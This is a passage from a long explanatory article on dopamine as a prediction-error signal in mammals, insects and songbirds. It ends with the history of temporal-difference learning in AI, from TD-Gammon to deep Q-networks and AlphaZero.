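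Their mice heard a half-second tone and received sweetened water one second after it ended. The water came whatever the mice did, but over 800 trials they got faster at collecting it. They began to lick and move before it arrived, and they reacted more quickly when it did. In the model, the error is the difference between how quickly the mouse collected the water and how quickly it expected to. Dopamine multiplies that error:

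change in behavior = dopamine × performance error

The difference from TD learning appears when the performance error is negative. If the error is −0.2 and the dopamine signal is 0.1, the change is their product, −0.02. Doubling the dopamine makes the change −0.04, so the animal becomes even less likely to repeat what it did. If dopamine were itself the error, as in TD learning, more of it should make the behavior more likely.

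To separate these predictions, Coddington and colleagues needed trials on which the error was usually negative. A mouse already licking when the water arrives collects it about as fast as it can, so chance variation mostly makes it slower than expected. A mouse not yet licking can easily do better than expected. The researchers therefore stimulated dopamine neurons with light as the water arrived, in one group only on trials with early licking and in another only on trials without it. They adjusted the light to roughly double the natural dopamine response.

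Mice given extra dopamine on the licking trials ended up licking less before the water came, and those given it on the other trials licked more. The dopamine response to the tone also shrank in the first group and grew in the second. None of the models that treated dopamine as an error signal, or as simply strengthening the latest behavior, predicted both results.

The experiment also raises the possibility that, in earlier work with light, some of the evidence that dopamine bursts act as errors came from bursts larger than the brain normally produces. When the researchers used longer and stronger stimulation on the licking trials, which they say is common in the field, the effect reversed and the mice licked more. They also paired a flash of light with stimulation alone. After five days, the flash caused a dopamine response in mice that had received the strong stimulation, but not in those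 that had received stimulation of natural size. Campbell and colleagues later did find a response to a cue after stimulation of about natural size, but it was very small.

This account would replace the TD error in the nucleus accumbens. However, the key groups were small, with five and six mice, and the test with strong stimulation used only four. To fit the results of that test, the model also had to assume that very large amounts of dopamine change the error as well as the learning rate.

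Joshua Dudman told The Transmitter that a learner should lower its learning rate as it approaches a good solution, as someone steering a boat should avoid overcorrecting. Engineers build adjustable learning rates into many programs for the same reason. Coddington added that dopamine neurons usually keep responding to rewards after training, even though a fully predicted reward should no longer evoke a response. Joe Paton thinks that policy learning may better explain learning in some parts of the brain, such as the cerebellum, while TD learning still goes on in the striatum.

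### Links between neutral cues

Animals also learn about events that bring no reward. In sensory preconditioning, a rat hears one neutral sound, A, followed by another, B. Later B comes before food, and finally the rat hears A alone. It looks for food, although food has never followed A. In Pavlov's experiment with the black square, the metronome already predicted food when the square appeared. Here, neither sound has any value when A and B first occur together, so the TD error is zero and a TD learner should learn nothing.

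In 2017 Melissa Sharpe and colleagues tested whether dopamine bursts can create such links. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues repeated the experiment and added a test of value in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020). The rats first learned that cue A led to a neutral cue, X. The researchers then presented A together with one of two new cues, C or D, always followed by X. Because A already predicted X, it should have blocked learning about C and D. But on the trials with C, light activated dopamine neurons for one second as X began. After X had been paired with food, the rats searched for food more when they heard C than when they heard D.

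The burst had therefore linked C to X. In TD learning, the burst should also have given C value, because a positive error raises the value of whatever came just before it. Rats will press a lever to turn on a cue that has value, and they did so for X, but they pressed no more for C than for D. *Preconditioned cues have no value* (Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum, 2017) had reported the same result for cues that rats linked without stimulation.

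Eight bursts might have been too few to create measurable value, so Sharpe and colleagues ran another experiment with more of them. In preconditioning, too many pairings of A and B weaken the final response to A. If a burst strengthens the link between A and B, adding bursts to ordinary pairings should also weaken the response, whereas a burst that adds value should increase it. The rats with bursts lost the normal preference for A. This is consistent with a stronger link, but it would also happen if the light had merely disturbed their learning.

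The bursts in these experiments lasted a second, much longer than the stimulation that Coddington and colleagues matched to a natural reward, so the experiments may not show what natural bursts do. *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships* (Roughley, Marcus and Killcross, 2021) provides evidence that does not depend on artificial bursts. Rats learned less about a pair of neutral cues after receiving a drug that blocks either D1 or D2 dopamine receptors. This shows that such learning uses dopamine, but not that dopamine carries a prediction error.

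### A change of flavor

If dopamine neurons signal errors in predicting sensory events, they should respond when a reward changes in kind but not in value. Yuji Takahashi and colleagues reported such responses in rats in 2017. In *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* (2019), Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues asked whether the neurons also signal which change occurred.

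In one experiment, rats collected one or three drops of grape or tropical punch Kool-Aid. The rats responded equally fast for both flavors and drank about the same amount of each when given a choice. The researchers recorded 30 neurons that they judged to be dopamine neurons. As a group, these neurons fired more at unexpected drops and less when expected drops were missing, as in TD learning. But they also fired more when the flavor changed without warning.

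Dopamine neurons fired more when the flavor changed, whether from grape to punch or from punch to grape, so neither a single neuron's activity nor the average showed which flavor had arrived. This is a problem for the idea that dopamine teaches animals about flavors, because a general signal of change doesn't specify what a cell in the striatum should learn. One answer is that dopamine only permits learning and the receiving region supplies the content.

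Stalnaker and colleagues found a possible alternative in the combined firing pattern of all 30 neurons. A computer could identify the new flavor from this pattern, but only for drops whose flavor had changed, and only in the early trials after the change. The information disappeared once the rats had learned to expect the new flavor, so the neurons were not simply responding to taste. However, the pattern combined neurons from seven rats, two of which contributed one neuron each, so it does not show that any single rat's striatum receives enough information to identify the flavor.

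Similar signals occur in people. *Identity prediction errors in the human midbrain update reward-identity expectations* (Howard and Kahnt, 2018) found that the midbrain responded when a food smell changed unexpectedly to another that people found equally pleasant. When Stalnaker and colleagues reanalyzed these brain scans, they could tell whether the unexpected smell was sweet or savory about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The scans measure blood flow, so they cannot establish that the signal came from dopamine neurons.

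Measurements of dopamine release have not always shown a response to changes in a reward's identity. In *Dynamic mesolimbic dopamine signaling during action sequence learning and expectation violation*, Collins, Greenfield and colleagues (2016) found that dopamine in the rat nucleus accumbens responded to an unexpected change in a reward's value, but not in its identity. The review *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* notes that another study using the same electrochemical method also found no response to identity.

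### Prediction errors without reward

In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine release while rats learned about neutral sounds. Fourteen rats heard sound A followed by B, and C followed by D, with no food. At first all four sounds caused a burst of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. The bursts shrank as the sounds became familiar, but those to B and D, which the rats could predict, shrank faster and further.

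Novelty alone should not produce this difference. To test whether prediction was responsible, the researchers reversed the order of the sounds for five other rats, so that B came before A and D before C. The responses to B and D, which had almost disappeared, returned at once. For six more rats, they kept A and C first but swapped the sounds that followed, so that D came after A and B after C. The responses to B and D increased here too, which means that the rats had learned which sound to expect, not just that some sound was coming.

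The evidence from the swap is weaker than that from the reversal. The extra response came late, and the researchers measured it one to three seconds after the sound began, a window they did not use for the earlier responses. In a later test, after B had been paired with food, the rats searched for food more at A than at C, but, puzzlingly, their dopamine responses to A and C were about the same. Switching off part of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, removed the difference in behavior and reduced the dopamine response to A. Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* that responses to changes of flavor also depend on this region and on the hippocampus.

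Geoffrey Schoenbaum is an author of almost all these rat studies of neutral cues and flavors, so the case that dopamine signals sensory prediction errors depends heavily on work from one laboratory.

### Successor representations and world models

Costa and colleagues suggest that their results fit a model with something like "successor representations", which Dayan had introduced as an extension of TD learning in 1993. Instead of predicting only reward, the learner predicts how often each kind of event will soon occur. For an event j, it stores a prediction M and corrects it with

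δⱼ = xⱼ + γMⱼ(next) − Mⱼ(current)

Here xⱼ is 1 if the event has just happened and 0 otherwise. The formula is the TD error with the event in place of the reward. When B follows A for the first time, the error for B is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. With α = 0.5, the prediction of B at A rises to 0.5 after this pairing and to 0.75 after a second, although neither cue has any value.

Successor representations do not fully explain how a rat comes to look for food in response to A. If the learner treats the food as part of B, A immediately inherits most of B's value. But in these experiments the food came after B, and the rat had never experienced A, B and food in one sequence, so it had to combine "A leads to B" with "B leads to food". A program can do this with a world model, which stores what usually follows each event and lets the program work out sequences it has never experienced. Sutton's Dyna, published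 in 1990, is such a program.

These findings extend the error from reward to events of any kind. Engineers had suitable algorithms well before the recordings, but the algorithms match the recordings only loosely. Each successor error has a sign, positive for the flavor that arrived and negative for the one that did not, while the average dopamine neuron fired more at both changes. The theory also needs many separate errors, and the main evidence that dopamine neurons could carry them comes from the 30 neurons that Stalnaker and colleagues analyzed.

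### Many kinds of dopamine neuron

In 2019, Ben Engelhard and colleagues published recordings from dopamine neurons in mice making decisions in a virtual maze. Some neurons responded to things the mice saw, and others to movement or to the demands of the decision. Nathaniel Daw, a theorist who worked on the data, told The Transmitter that he had expected a simple reward prediction error to explain the responses, but it did not.

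Rachel Lee, Engelhard, Daw and others proposed a way to keep the common error signal in 2024. In their feature-specific model, each dopamine neuron receives information about only some features of the world. If the total value is a sum of contributions from different features, the TD error can be split up too. For feature i, with value Vᵢ and N features in all,

δᵢ = r/N + γVᵢ(next) − Vᵢ(current)

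The δᵢ add up to the usual δ. Suppose a mouse turns a corner, gets no reward, and γ is 1. What it now sees raises the visual part of the value from 0.2 to 0.6, while its new position lowers the position part from 0.5 to 0.1. A neuron for visual features has an error of +0.4 and fires a burst, while a neuron for position has an error of −0.4 and pauses. An experimenter would describe one as a visual neuron and the other as a position neuron, but their errors add up to zero, which is correct if the mouse's expected future reward has not changed. When an unexpected reward arrives, every neuron receives a share of it and they all respond alike.

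The model preserves the TD account and needs no new algorithm, since Samuel's checkers program already scored positions as a weighted sum of features. However, it requires the errors to be combined somewhere, and a part of the striatum that receives dopamine from only a few kinds of neuron gets only part of the error. Dudman objects that the model fits the general pattern of the recordings but not their exact numbers. The model lets modelers choose features as well as states, and a wide enough choice of features could imitate many kinds of diversity.

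The feature-specific model cannot easily explain all the signals described above. Its neurons should respond to a movement only to the extent that the movement changes the expected reward, but the signal in the tail of the striatum did not depend on reward. They also should not respond to sounds that have no value. Dudhabhate and Costa explain part of the diversity more simply, by noting that dopamine neurons with different targets also differ in the genes they express and in their activity. They point out that nobody would expect most other chemical signals in the brain to do a single job everywhere.

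Dopamine also fluctuates when nothing in particular is happening. Nicolas Tritsch, who led a 2023 study of mice sitting still, told The Transmitter that these fluctuations were large enough to overshadow the response to a reward. A cell in the striatum would then have trouble learning from the reward signal alone.

### Partial errors over weeks of training

Most of the classic recordings came from animals that already knew their task. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (Liebana, Laffere and colleagues, 2025) followed mice from their first day of training. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a wheel to bring it to the center. Thirty of 40 mice learned to do this correctly at least 70 percent of the time, in a median of 19 days.

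Some mice learned to respond to patterns on both sides, while others paid attention to only one side. Such a mouse might turn the wheel one way when it saw a pattern on the left and the other way when it did not. This worked equally well because only one pattern appeared at a time. A mouse's early preference for turning one way predicted which strategy it would use weeks later.

Dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum reflected these strategies. In a mouse that used only the left pattern, dopamine began to rise when that pattern appeared, and its response to the subsequent water shrank. When the pattern was on the right, dopamine responded little to the pattern and strongly to the water. Yet the mouse was equally likely to be correct on both sides, so it had equally good reason to expect water.

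Suppose the mouse is right 80 percent of the time on each side. A reward prediction error that used all the available information would be 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 when the water arrived on either side. An error based only on the left pattern, which the mouse had learned about, would be 0.2 after the left pattern but 1 after the right, because the absence of a left pattern adds nothing to the prediction. The recordings resembled the second error. Liebana and colleagues also used light to change dopamine release and found that this altered only the associations between patterns and choices, whereas real rewards had broader effects.

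They reproduced these results with a deep neural network, a program with several layers of adjustable connections, in which different teaching signals train different connections. Like the mice, the network changed little for long periods as it moved from one strategy to the next. Its early bias determined which strategy came next, because changing one layer affects how quickly the others can learn. A standard TD model with fixed states cannot reproduce this behavior because its designer chooses in advance what the animal should notice.

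In this account, dopamine still signals errors in predicting reward, but each signal uses only part of what the animal knows. Engineers already trained deep networks by reinforcement, but usually with a single error calculated from the whole prediction. Liebana and colleagues needed the less familiar partial errors to match both the dopamine recordings and the effects of light.

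## Prediction-error learning in bees, flies and songbirds

The last ancestor that insects share with mammals lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a simple brain. If insects also learn from prediction errors, either both lines inherited this kind of learning from that ancestor or it evolved more than once.

Insects and mammals both use dopamine, but this doesn't show that they learn by the same rule, because dopamine could signal food itself in one animal and a prediction error in another. Experiments need to test whether the signal depends on the difference between what the animal got and what it expected, and whether the animal can then use a learned expectation to learn about earlier cues, as in TD learning.

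### A reward neuron in the honeybee

A hungry honeybee sticks out its tongue when sugar water touches its antennae. After one pairing of an odor with sugar, it sticks out its tongue for the odor alone. Hammer (1993), in *An Identified Neuron Mediates the Unconditioned Stimulus in Associative Olfactory Learning*, traced the sugar signal used in this learning to one neuron, VUMmx1. The neuron branches into the odor-processing regions on both sides of the brain, including the mushroom bodies, a pair of structures important for insect learning.

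Hammer presented an odor and then passed current into the neuron to make it fire, instead of giving sugar. The bees learned the odor as if they had been fed. If the current came before the odor, they did not learn it. The experiment showed that activity in one identified neuron could substitute for a reward, twenty years before the optogenetic experiments on dopamine neurons.

After training, VUMmx1 also responded more strongly to the learned odor, as dopamine neurons do in monkeys. The monkey neurons also respond less to a reward the animal expects. Menzel (2022), in *In Search for the Retrievable Memory Trace in an Insect Brain*, says that VUMmx1 likewise responds less to expected sugar and codes a prediction error much as mammalian dopamine neurons do. But Webb (2024), in *Beyond prediction error*, a review of 25 years of mushroom body models, found only one example trace of this weaker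 response, in a later review article and without a clear published source. The weaker response is needed to show a prediction error, because a neuron that had simply come to respond to the odor as it does to sugar would also respond more to the odor. Nobody seems to have measured the weaker response properly.

VUMmx1 releases octopamine, a chemical related to noradrenaline, and not dopamine.

### The simulated bee

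Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski modeled the bee neuron VUMmx1 before they matched monkey dopamine to TD learning. *Foraging in an Uncertain Environment Using Predictive Hebbian Learning* described their model of a foraging bee, and a fuller version followed in 1995, the year before their dopamine paper. The model's unit P, based on VUMmx1, uses the same error formula as the P of the dopamine model, with nectar as the reward. The simulated bee flies over blue and yellow flowers, and P's output determines whether it keeps going or turns in a random direction.

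The model reproduced the ecologist Leslie Real's finding that bumblebees prefer flowers with a steady yield to flowers with the same average yield but more variation. A high learning rate is enough to produce this preference. Suppose every blue flower holds 2 units of nectar, while a third of the yellow ones hold 6 and the rest are empty, so both colors average 2. With a learning rate of α = 0.9, a single empty yellow flower cuts the prediction for yellow from 2 to 0.2. The bee then goes to the blue flowers, so it doesn't correct its estimate for yellow.

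This is good evidence that error correction can explain how bees forage, but weak evidence for temporal-difference learning. A bee gets its nectar almost as soon as it lands, so it has no long chain of predictions to learn. Webb considers the model's learning essentially equivalent to earlier simulations of bees that used the Rescorla–Wagner rule. The model also could not show that VUMmx1 computes an error, because the modelers had given P the error formula.

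### How the fly's mushroom body could compute an error

Fruit flies are easier to study because researchers have mapped nearly all the connections in their brains and can switch chosen cells on and off. Each odor activates a small set of Kenyon cells in the mushroom body. Kenyon cells connect to far fewer output neurons, some of which promote approach and others avoidance. Dopamine neurons divide the mushroom body into compartments. When a Kenyon cell and the local dopamine neuron are active together, the Kenyon cell's connection to the output neuron usually weakens. Sugar activates dopamine neurons in the compartments whose output neurons promote avoidance, so when an odor comes with sugar, the fly learns to like the odor by weakening its tendency to avoid it.

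Output neurons also send signals back to dopamine neurons, directly or through other cells. In fly larvae, according to work that Webb reviews, these return paths can supply more than half of a dopamine neuron's input. Bennett, Philippides and Nowotny (2021), in *Learning with reinforcement prediction errors*, proposed that the loops compute a prediction error. As *Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation* sets out the simplest version, avoidance outputs M₋ excite the reward dopamine neurons, and approach outputs M₊ excite the punishment ones:

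D₊ = R₊ + M₋

D₋ = R₋ + M₊

R₊ and R₋ are the reward and punishment that the fly receives. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

D₊ − D₋ = (R₊ − R₋) − (M₊ − M₋)

The first bracket is the outcome and the second is the prediction, so the difference between the two groups of dopamine neurons is a prediction error. Suppose both outputs start at 1 and the sugar is worth 0.5:

| Situation | M₊ | M₋ | D₊ | D₋ | Error |
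|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sugar with the odor | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Sugar after learning | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Odor after learning, no sugar | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

No single cell has to signal the whole error. In this arrangement, the fly cannot learn to predict a reward larger than 1, because M₋ cannot fall below zero. The modelers also had to add a way for connections to recover, since experience would otherwise eventually weaken them all to zero.

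But the loop computes Rescorla and Wagner's error, not the TD error, because it subtracts the current prediction but has no term for a later one. In the last row, the trained odor by itself produces a negative error. A TD learner should have a positive error when the odor appears and a negative one only when the sugar fails to arrive.

### What insects learn

Flies can do second-order conditioning, as Pavlov's dog did with the black square. After a fly learns that an odor brings sugar, a particular excitatory neuron responds more to that odor and activates dopamine neurons in other compartments. A compartment with slow, stable memory can thus train faster ones. This circuit implements the secondary reinforcement Minsky described. It supplies something like the V(next) in the TD error, but second-order conditioning could work without subtracting V(current), so it does not show that flies compute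 a temporal difference.

When a fly smells an odor that used to come with a shock and no shock follows, the omission activates its reward dopamine neurons, and the fly forms a second memory that opposes the first. Extinction therefore requires some kind of expectation, because a missing shock can have this effect only if the fly's brain has stored something about the shock.

Blocking has been harder to find. Webb reports that researchers described it in bees but did not clearly reproduce it under careful controls, and that an experiment with pairs of odors found none in flies. Bennett and colleagues showed that a learner can use prediction errors and still fail to show blocking. A mixture of two odors may smell to the insect like a new odor, so the old prediction no longer applies. This is a reasonable explanation for flies but a weaker one for bees. According to Menzel, bees seem to treat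 a mixture as its components plus something unique to the combination. If so, the old odor's prediction still applies in full and should block learning about the new odor.

The best evidence comes from crickets. In *Critical evidence for the prediction error theory in associative learning*, crickets first learned that one cue predicted water, then failed to learn about a second cue presented with the first. This effect, called blocking, appeared after a single trial with both cues, which fits a missing prediction error better than a gradual loss of attention to the added cue.

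The same experimenters then trained crickets with a cue and water after giving them a drug that blocks octopamine's effects. Their circuit model implied that the drug would prevent the crickets from learning to respond to the cue but not from learning that it predicted water. Later training without the drug should then also fail, because the water would no longer be a surprise. It did, and they called this effect "auto-blocking". *Roles of dopamine neurons in mediating the prediction error in aversive learning* (Terao and Mizunami, 2017) reported both blocking and auto-blocking with salt water as a punishment, a form of learning that depends on dopamine. Crickets therefore appear to apply the same rule through two chemicals. However, the researchers inferred the error from behavior and the effects of drugs, and did not record it in a neuron.

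Flies also divide their choices between two odors roughly in proportion to the rewards each has brought. *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila* attributes this to changes in the mushroom body that depend on how much reward the fly expects, but does not establish how the fly's brain computes that expectation.

### What the fly's dopamine neurons do

*Trace Conditioning in Drosophila Induces Associative Plasticity in Mushroom Body Kenyon Cells* recorded dopamine responses in flies that had learned to expect a shock after an odor, looking for the pattern seen in monkeys. The response to the odor grew in eight of nine compartments, beginning after the first trial. But an expected shock produced as large a response as an unexpected one, and leaving out the shock changed nothing, which counts against a prediction error in these cells. The stronger odor response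 is also hard to reconcile with the simple loop above, in which training with shock should weaken the punishment neurons' response to the odor.

Choi, Srinivasan and Grover (2026), in *Multi-timescale learning signals in Drosophila dopaminergic neurons*, did find the pattern in the PPM3 group of dopamine neurons. As flies learned, the neurons' activity moved from the shock to the cue. It fell when an expected shock did not come and rose when the shock was stronger than expected. When the experimenters put a gap between cue and shock, the neurons also developed a response that anticipated the time of the shock.

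This is the closest match to the monkey recordings in any insect so far. Oddly, PPM3 neurons mainly supply the central complex, a region that helps control movement, rather than the well-studied loops of the mushroom body, so both sets of recordings can be right. PPM3 activity also changed slowly over many trials as the behavior settled, and a TD error has no such component.

Other fly dopamine neurons appear to signal something closer to value than to prediction error. *Dopamine-mediated interactions between short- and long-term memory dynamics*, which used voltage imaging in more than 500 flies, reports that neurons supplying the mushroom body signaled how good or bad odors, rewards and punishments were, whether this value was learned or innate.

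### Learning without an error signal

Simple conditioning doesn't require an error signal. In *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026), a model built on the fly's wiring weakens a connection whenever a Kenyon cell and dopamine are active together, without comparing reward with expectation. The model reached a learning accuracy of at least 80 percent with 95 of 200 combinations of settings for physiology that nobody has measured. But it learned poorly with the settings that best matched imaging data, so it may lack something the real fly has.

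Even the leveling off of learning is poor evidence of a prediction error, because a connection that simply weakens a little on each trial also stops changing once it reaches zero. *A Mechanistic Model for Reward Prediction and Extinction Learning* nevertheless treats the leveling off as a match with prediction-error theory.

More complicated learning is more informative than simple conditioning. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* trained a network laid out roughly like the mushroom body on several conditioning tasks, without requiring it to compute errors. The network needed the connections among output, feedback and dopamine neurons for extinction and second-order conditioning, but not for simple conditioning. Its dopamine neurons behaved in many different ways, and their activity could be read as something like a prediction error only when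 they were considered together.

Webb warns that researchers who start from prediction-error theory may see it in whatever circuit they study. The warning seems justified, since researchers have found plausible loops more easily than cells that behave as the theory requires. Two models of how the mushroom body could implement an error rule predict opposite changes in dopamine activity as an animal learns, and there is evidence for each.

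### How songbirds correct their singing

Songbirds provide much clearer recordings. A young male zebra finch memorizes an adult's song, then practices for weeks until his own resembles it. He is not fed for singing well. *Correctness is its own reward* describes this as reinforcement learning in which the bird has to produce the reward himself, by comparing what he hears himself sing with the song he memorized.

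In 2016 Vikram Gadagkar, Jesse Goldberg and colleagues recorded midbrain dopamine neurons while adult finches sang. On some renditions of a chosen syllable, they played a sound that made the bird seem to have sung it badly. The neurons fired less after a distorted syllable. When the syllable was not distorted, the neurons fired a burst at the moment the distortion would have come. The bird sang no better than usual on those occasions, but it sang better than it had recently come to expect.

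The signal also seems to matter for learning. *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds* found that Bengalese finches with less dopamine were worse at adjusting their song to artificial errors in what they heard. *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement* (Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues, 2025) extended the account to finches learning their song naturally.

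Yet songbirds do not count as another origin, because birds and mammals inherited this system from a common ancestor. The dopamine cells belong to the same midbrain groups as in monkeys, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra, and they connect to Area X, which is part of the bird's basal ganglia. Lampreys, whose line split off before jaws evolved, have basal ganglia with the same basic layout. The input changed in songbirds, where the reward term reflects how well the bird sang instead of how much it ate. This reuse is good evidence that the error calculation works with more than food and juice.

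### One origin or several

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from similar facts about insects. *Four individually identified paired dopamine neurons signal taste punishment in larval Drosophila* notes that a larva's dopamine neurons are organized much like the mammalian basal ganglia, and suggests that few efficient circuits for such learning may exist, which would favor separate origins. *Individual dopaminergic neurons induce unique, yet overlapping combinations of behavioural modulations* calls dopamine's teaching role highly conserved, which favors inheritance. Both can be right, because a teaching signal need not be a prediction error. The common ancestor may have had dopamine neurons that strengthened or weakened connections when food appeared, and its descendants may have separately evolved the subtraction of expected reward from actual reward.

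Agüera y Arcas proposes a similar history for vertebrates. He argues that dopamine signaled nearby food in the earliest animals with heads and two matching sides, which is already a simple prediction, and that the signal came to resemble a TD error as the brain regions sending signals to the dopamine neurons and receiving signals from them grew. If so, any error signal in insects arose separately. His account is an inference, since no one can record from the neurons of those early animals.

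The differences in mechanism also suggest separate origins. Flies learn mainly by weakening connections and divide learning between opposing groups of dopamine neurons, while bees and crickets use octopamine for reward. These differences don't prove separate origins, because evolution can replace the parts of an inherited system while its function stays the same.

At present, the case for a separate insect origin is therefore plausible for Rescorla-Wagner errors but much weaker for temporal-difference errors. Only the PPM3 recordings show most of the classic responses, and no one has tested those neurons with the chains of cues that distinguish the two rules.

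The most useful recording would be from VUMmx1 in honeybees. An experimenter could adapt the test proposed for monkeys in the 1997 article by presenting odor A, odor B and then sugar at fixed intervals, and later omitting B. A TD neuron should fire less when B was due, while a neuron whose firing reflects only the difference between actual and expected sugar should show no change then. Menzel describes VUMmx1's response to sugar as long-lasting, so the intervals would have to be long enough that the responses don't overlap.

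Clear evidence of prediction errors in an octopamine neuron would show that a different kind of cell, using a different chemical, runs the same algorithm. To argue that the algorithm evolved separately in insects and vertebrates, researchers would still need recordings from simpler relatives of each, such as marine worms on the insect side and the small, fishlike amphioxus on the vertebrate side. If those animals learned from reward but their teaching neurons responded the same way to expected and unexpected rewards, it would be hard to argue that insects and vertebrates inherited the algorithm from a common ancestor, unless the worm and amphioxus lineages had both lost it.

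## What temporal-difference learning has done for AI

Engineers have had a general form of TD learning since 1988. For the next 25 years it had one famous success, a program that played backgammon. It then helped start the boom in deep reinforcement learning, but most of what today's language models can do comes from other methods.

### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro of IBM built Neurogammon, a neural network that learned from recorded expert games and won the backgammon championship at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. He then trained its successor, TD-Gammon, with TD learning instead of expert games. Tesauro's *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* describes this as apparently the first use of Sutton's algorithm on a complex task.

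TD-Gammon's network takes in a board position and estimates how likely each side is to win. After each roll of the dice, the program scores the positions it could reach, usually about 20, and moves to the best one. It plays both sides, and after every move it changes each weight w in the network by

Δw = α × [V(next) − V(current)] × (recent influence of w)

The last term measures how much the weight affected recent predictions, and Sutton's λ sets how much less the earlier ones count. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces V(next). This ties the predictions to winning, which Samuel's checkers program had failed to do.

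The network began with random weights, so its first games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, reports that within a few thousand games it had learned elementary tactics, such as hitting exposed pieces. After 200,000 games it played about as well as Neurogammon, although nobody had told it anything about strategy. Tesauro then added the features he had designed by hand for Neurogammon, such as the strength of a blockade, and later versions also looked ahead a move or two. Sutton and Barto list the results against leading human players:

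| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Lost by 13 points over 51 games |
| 2.0 | Lost by 7 points over 38 games |
| 2.1 | Lost by 1 point over 40 games |
| 3.0 | Won by 6 points over 20 games |

These matches are short for a game with dice, but later analysis of individual moves also favored the program. Top players changed how they played some opening positions because of the program.

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, examined how much of this was due to TD learning by training a similar network without it. In each round, they made small random changes to a copy of the champion network's weights, played the copy against the champion, and moved the champion's weights 5 percent of the way toward the copy's if the copy won. After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40 percent of its games against a moderately good program that Tesauro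 had trained on experts' preferences.

Pollack and Blair concluded that TD learning had helped but was not essential, and that backgammon suits learning by self-play. The dice force a program to explore many positions, and a lucky roll can reverse a game even late on, so a weak player sometimes wins. Pollack and Blair are probably right that the game made learning easier. But their player lost most of its games against a moderately good program, while TD-Gammon came close to the world's best players. Their experiment therefore does not show that random changes could have replaced TD learning at that level.

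### Harder games

Attempts to repeat the success in chess, checkers and Go went less well. Dayan and Sejnowski, two of the theorists who later matched dopamine to the TD error, worked with Schraudolph on Go. In 1993 they applied Tesauro's method to a small 9×9 board, and the network needed 659,000 games to beat a weak program. A network designed around the layout of the board and trained partly on competent play needed only 3,000 games to beat a commercial program set to a low level. Both networks used the same learning rule, so the improvement came from what the researchers knew about Go.

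There was also a mathematical problem. TD learning is reliable when a program stores a separate value for each state, but a neural network uses the same weights for many states, so correcting one value changes others. In an example from Sutton and Barto, a learner has a single weight w, and estimates the value of one state as w and of the next as 2w. There are no rewards, so both values should be 0. If w is 1 and γ is 0.9, the step between the states gives an error of

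δ = 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8

With α = 0.1, w rises to 1.08. This raises the second state's value to 2.16, so the next error is larger. If the learner keeps practicing only this step, w grows without limit. Practicing what happens after the second state would bring w back down, because no reward ever comes. The danger arises when a program combines shared weights, learning from its own predictions, and practice on a different mix of experiences than its own policy would produce.

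For years, most researchers avoided this danger by using weighted sums of features, which behave more predictably. But someone had to choose good features for each new problem.

### Deep Q-networks

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, returned to neural networks. Their deep Q-network (DQN) saw only the screen, the score and the available actions. It used Watkins's Q-learning, which has a TD error for each action:

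δ = r + γ × (highest Q in the next state) − Q(current state, chosen action)

DQN beat earlier learning programs on six of seven Atari games and a human expert on three. In a 2015 extension to 49 games, it beat a professional games tester on 22 and reached at least 75 percent of the tester's score on 29. The researchers used the same design and settings for every game but trained a separate network for each.

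The error term was essentially the one from the 1980s. What had changed was the equipment around it:

- Deep networks. DQN's layers learned to pick out useful patterns from the screen, so nobody had to design features for each game. One layer alone had about 1.6 million weights, while the first layer of the early TD-Gammon had about 8,000. When the researchers replaced the deep network with a single layer, scores fell sharply on all five games they tested.
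- Stored experience. Successive frames are nearly identical, and a program that learns from them in order can overreact to whatever it has just been doing. DQN kept its last million experiences and practiced on random samples of them, a method that Long-Ji Lin had studied in 1992. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* describes a severe drop in performance without it.
- A frozen copy. In the 2015 version, a copy of the network supplied the value of the next state. The copy stayed fixed for many updates at a time, so a correction could not immediately move its own target as in the example with w and 2w.
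- Computing power. DQN trained on 50 million frames per game, equal to about 38 days of play. The human tester had practiced each game for two hours.

DQN did only about as well as random play on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must complete a long series of steps before scoring. Distributional methods later raised average scores, but they still needed a lot of practice.

### Programs that learn from final outcomes

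The most famous game-playing programs after DQN did not train their value networks with TD errors. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, first learned to imitate moves from expert games, then improved by playing against itself. DeepMind then trained a separate value network on the final results of self-play games to predict who would win. Sutton and Barto write that DeepMind could have tried Tesauro's method here but chose one that seemed more promising for Go.

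The result of a single game is a noisy measure of how good any one position was, as in Sutton's 1988 example of the lucky win. But when a computer can play millions of games, the noise averages out and waiting for the result has little disadvantage.

AlphaZero, which mastered chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone in 2017, also trained its value network on the final results of games. When choosing a move, it searched ahead and used its estimates of later positions to judge the current one, much as Samuel's program had. Like TD-Gammon, it learned to evaluate positions through self-play, but its value network did not learn from its own later predictions.

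OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which reached professional level at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II in 2019, both used TD errors. DeepMind's MuZero learned from the final results of board games, but for Atari games it used the rewards from several steps plus its own prediction of later rewards. Learning from one's own predictions in this way, called bootstrapping, is most useful when an episode is long and rewards arrive along the way.

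### Critics in language-model training

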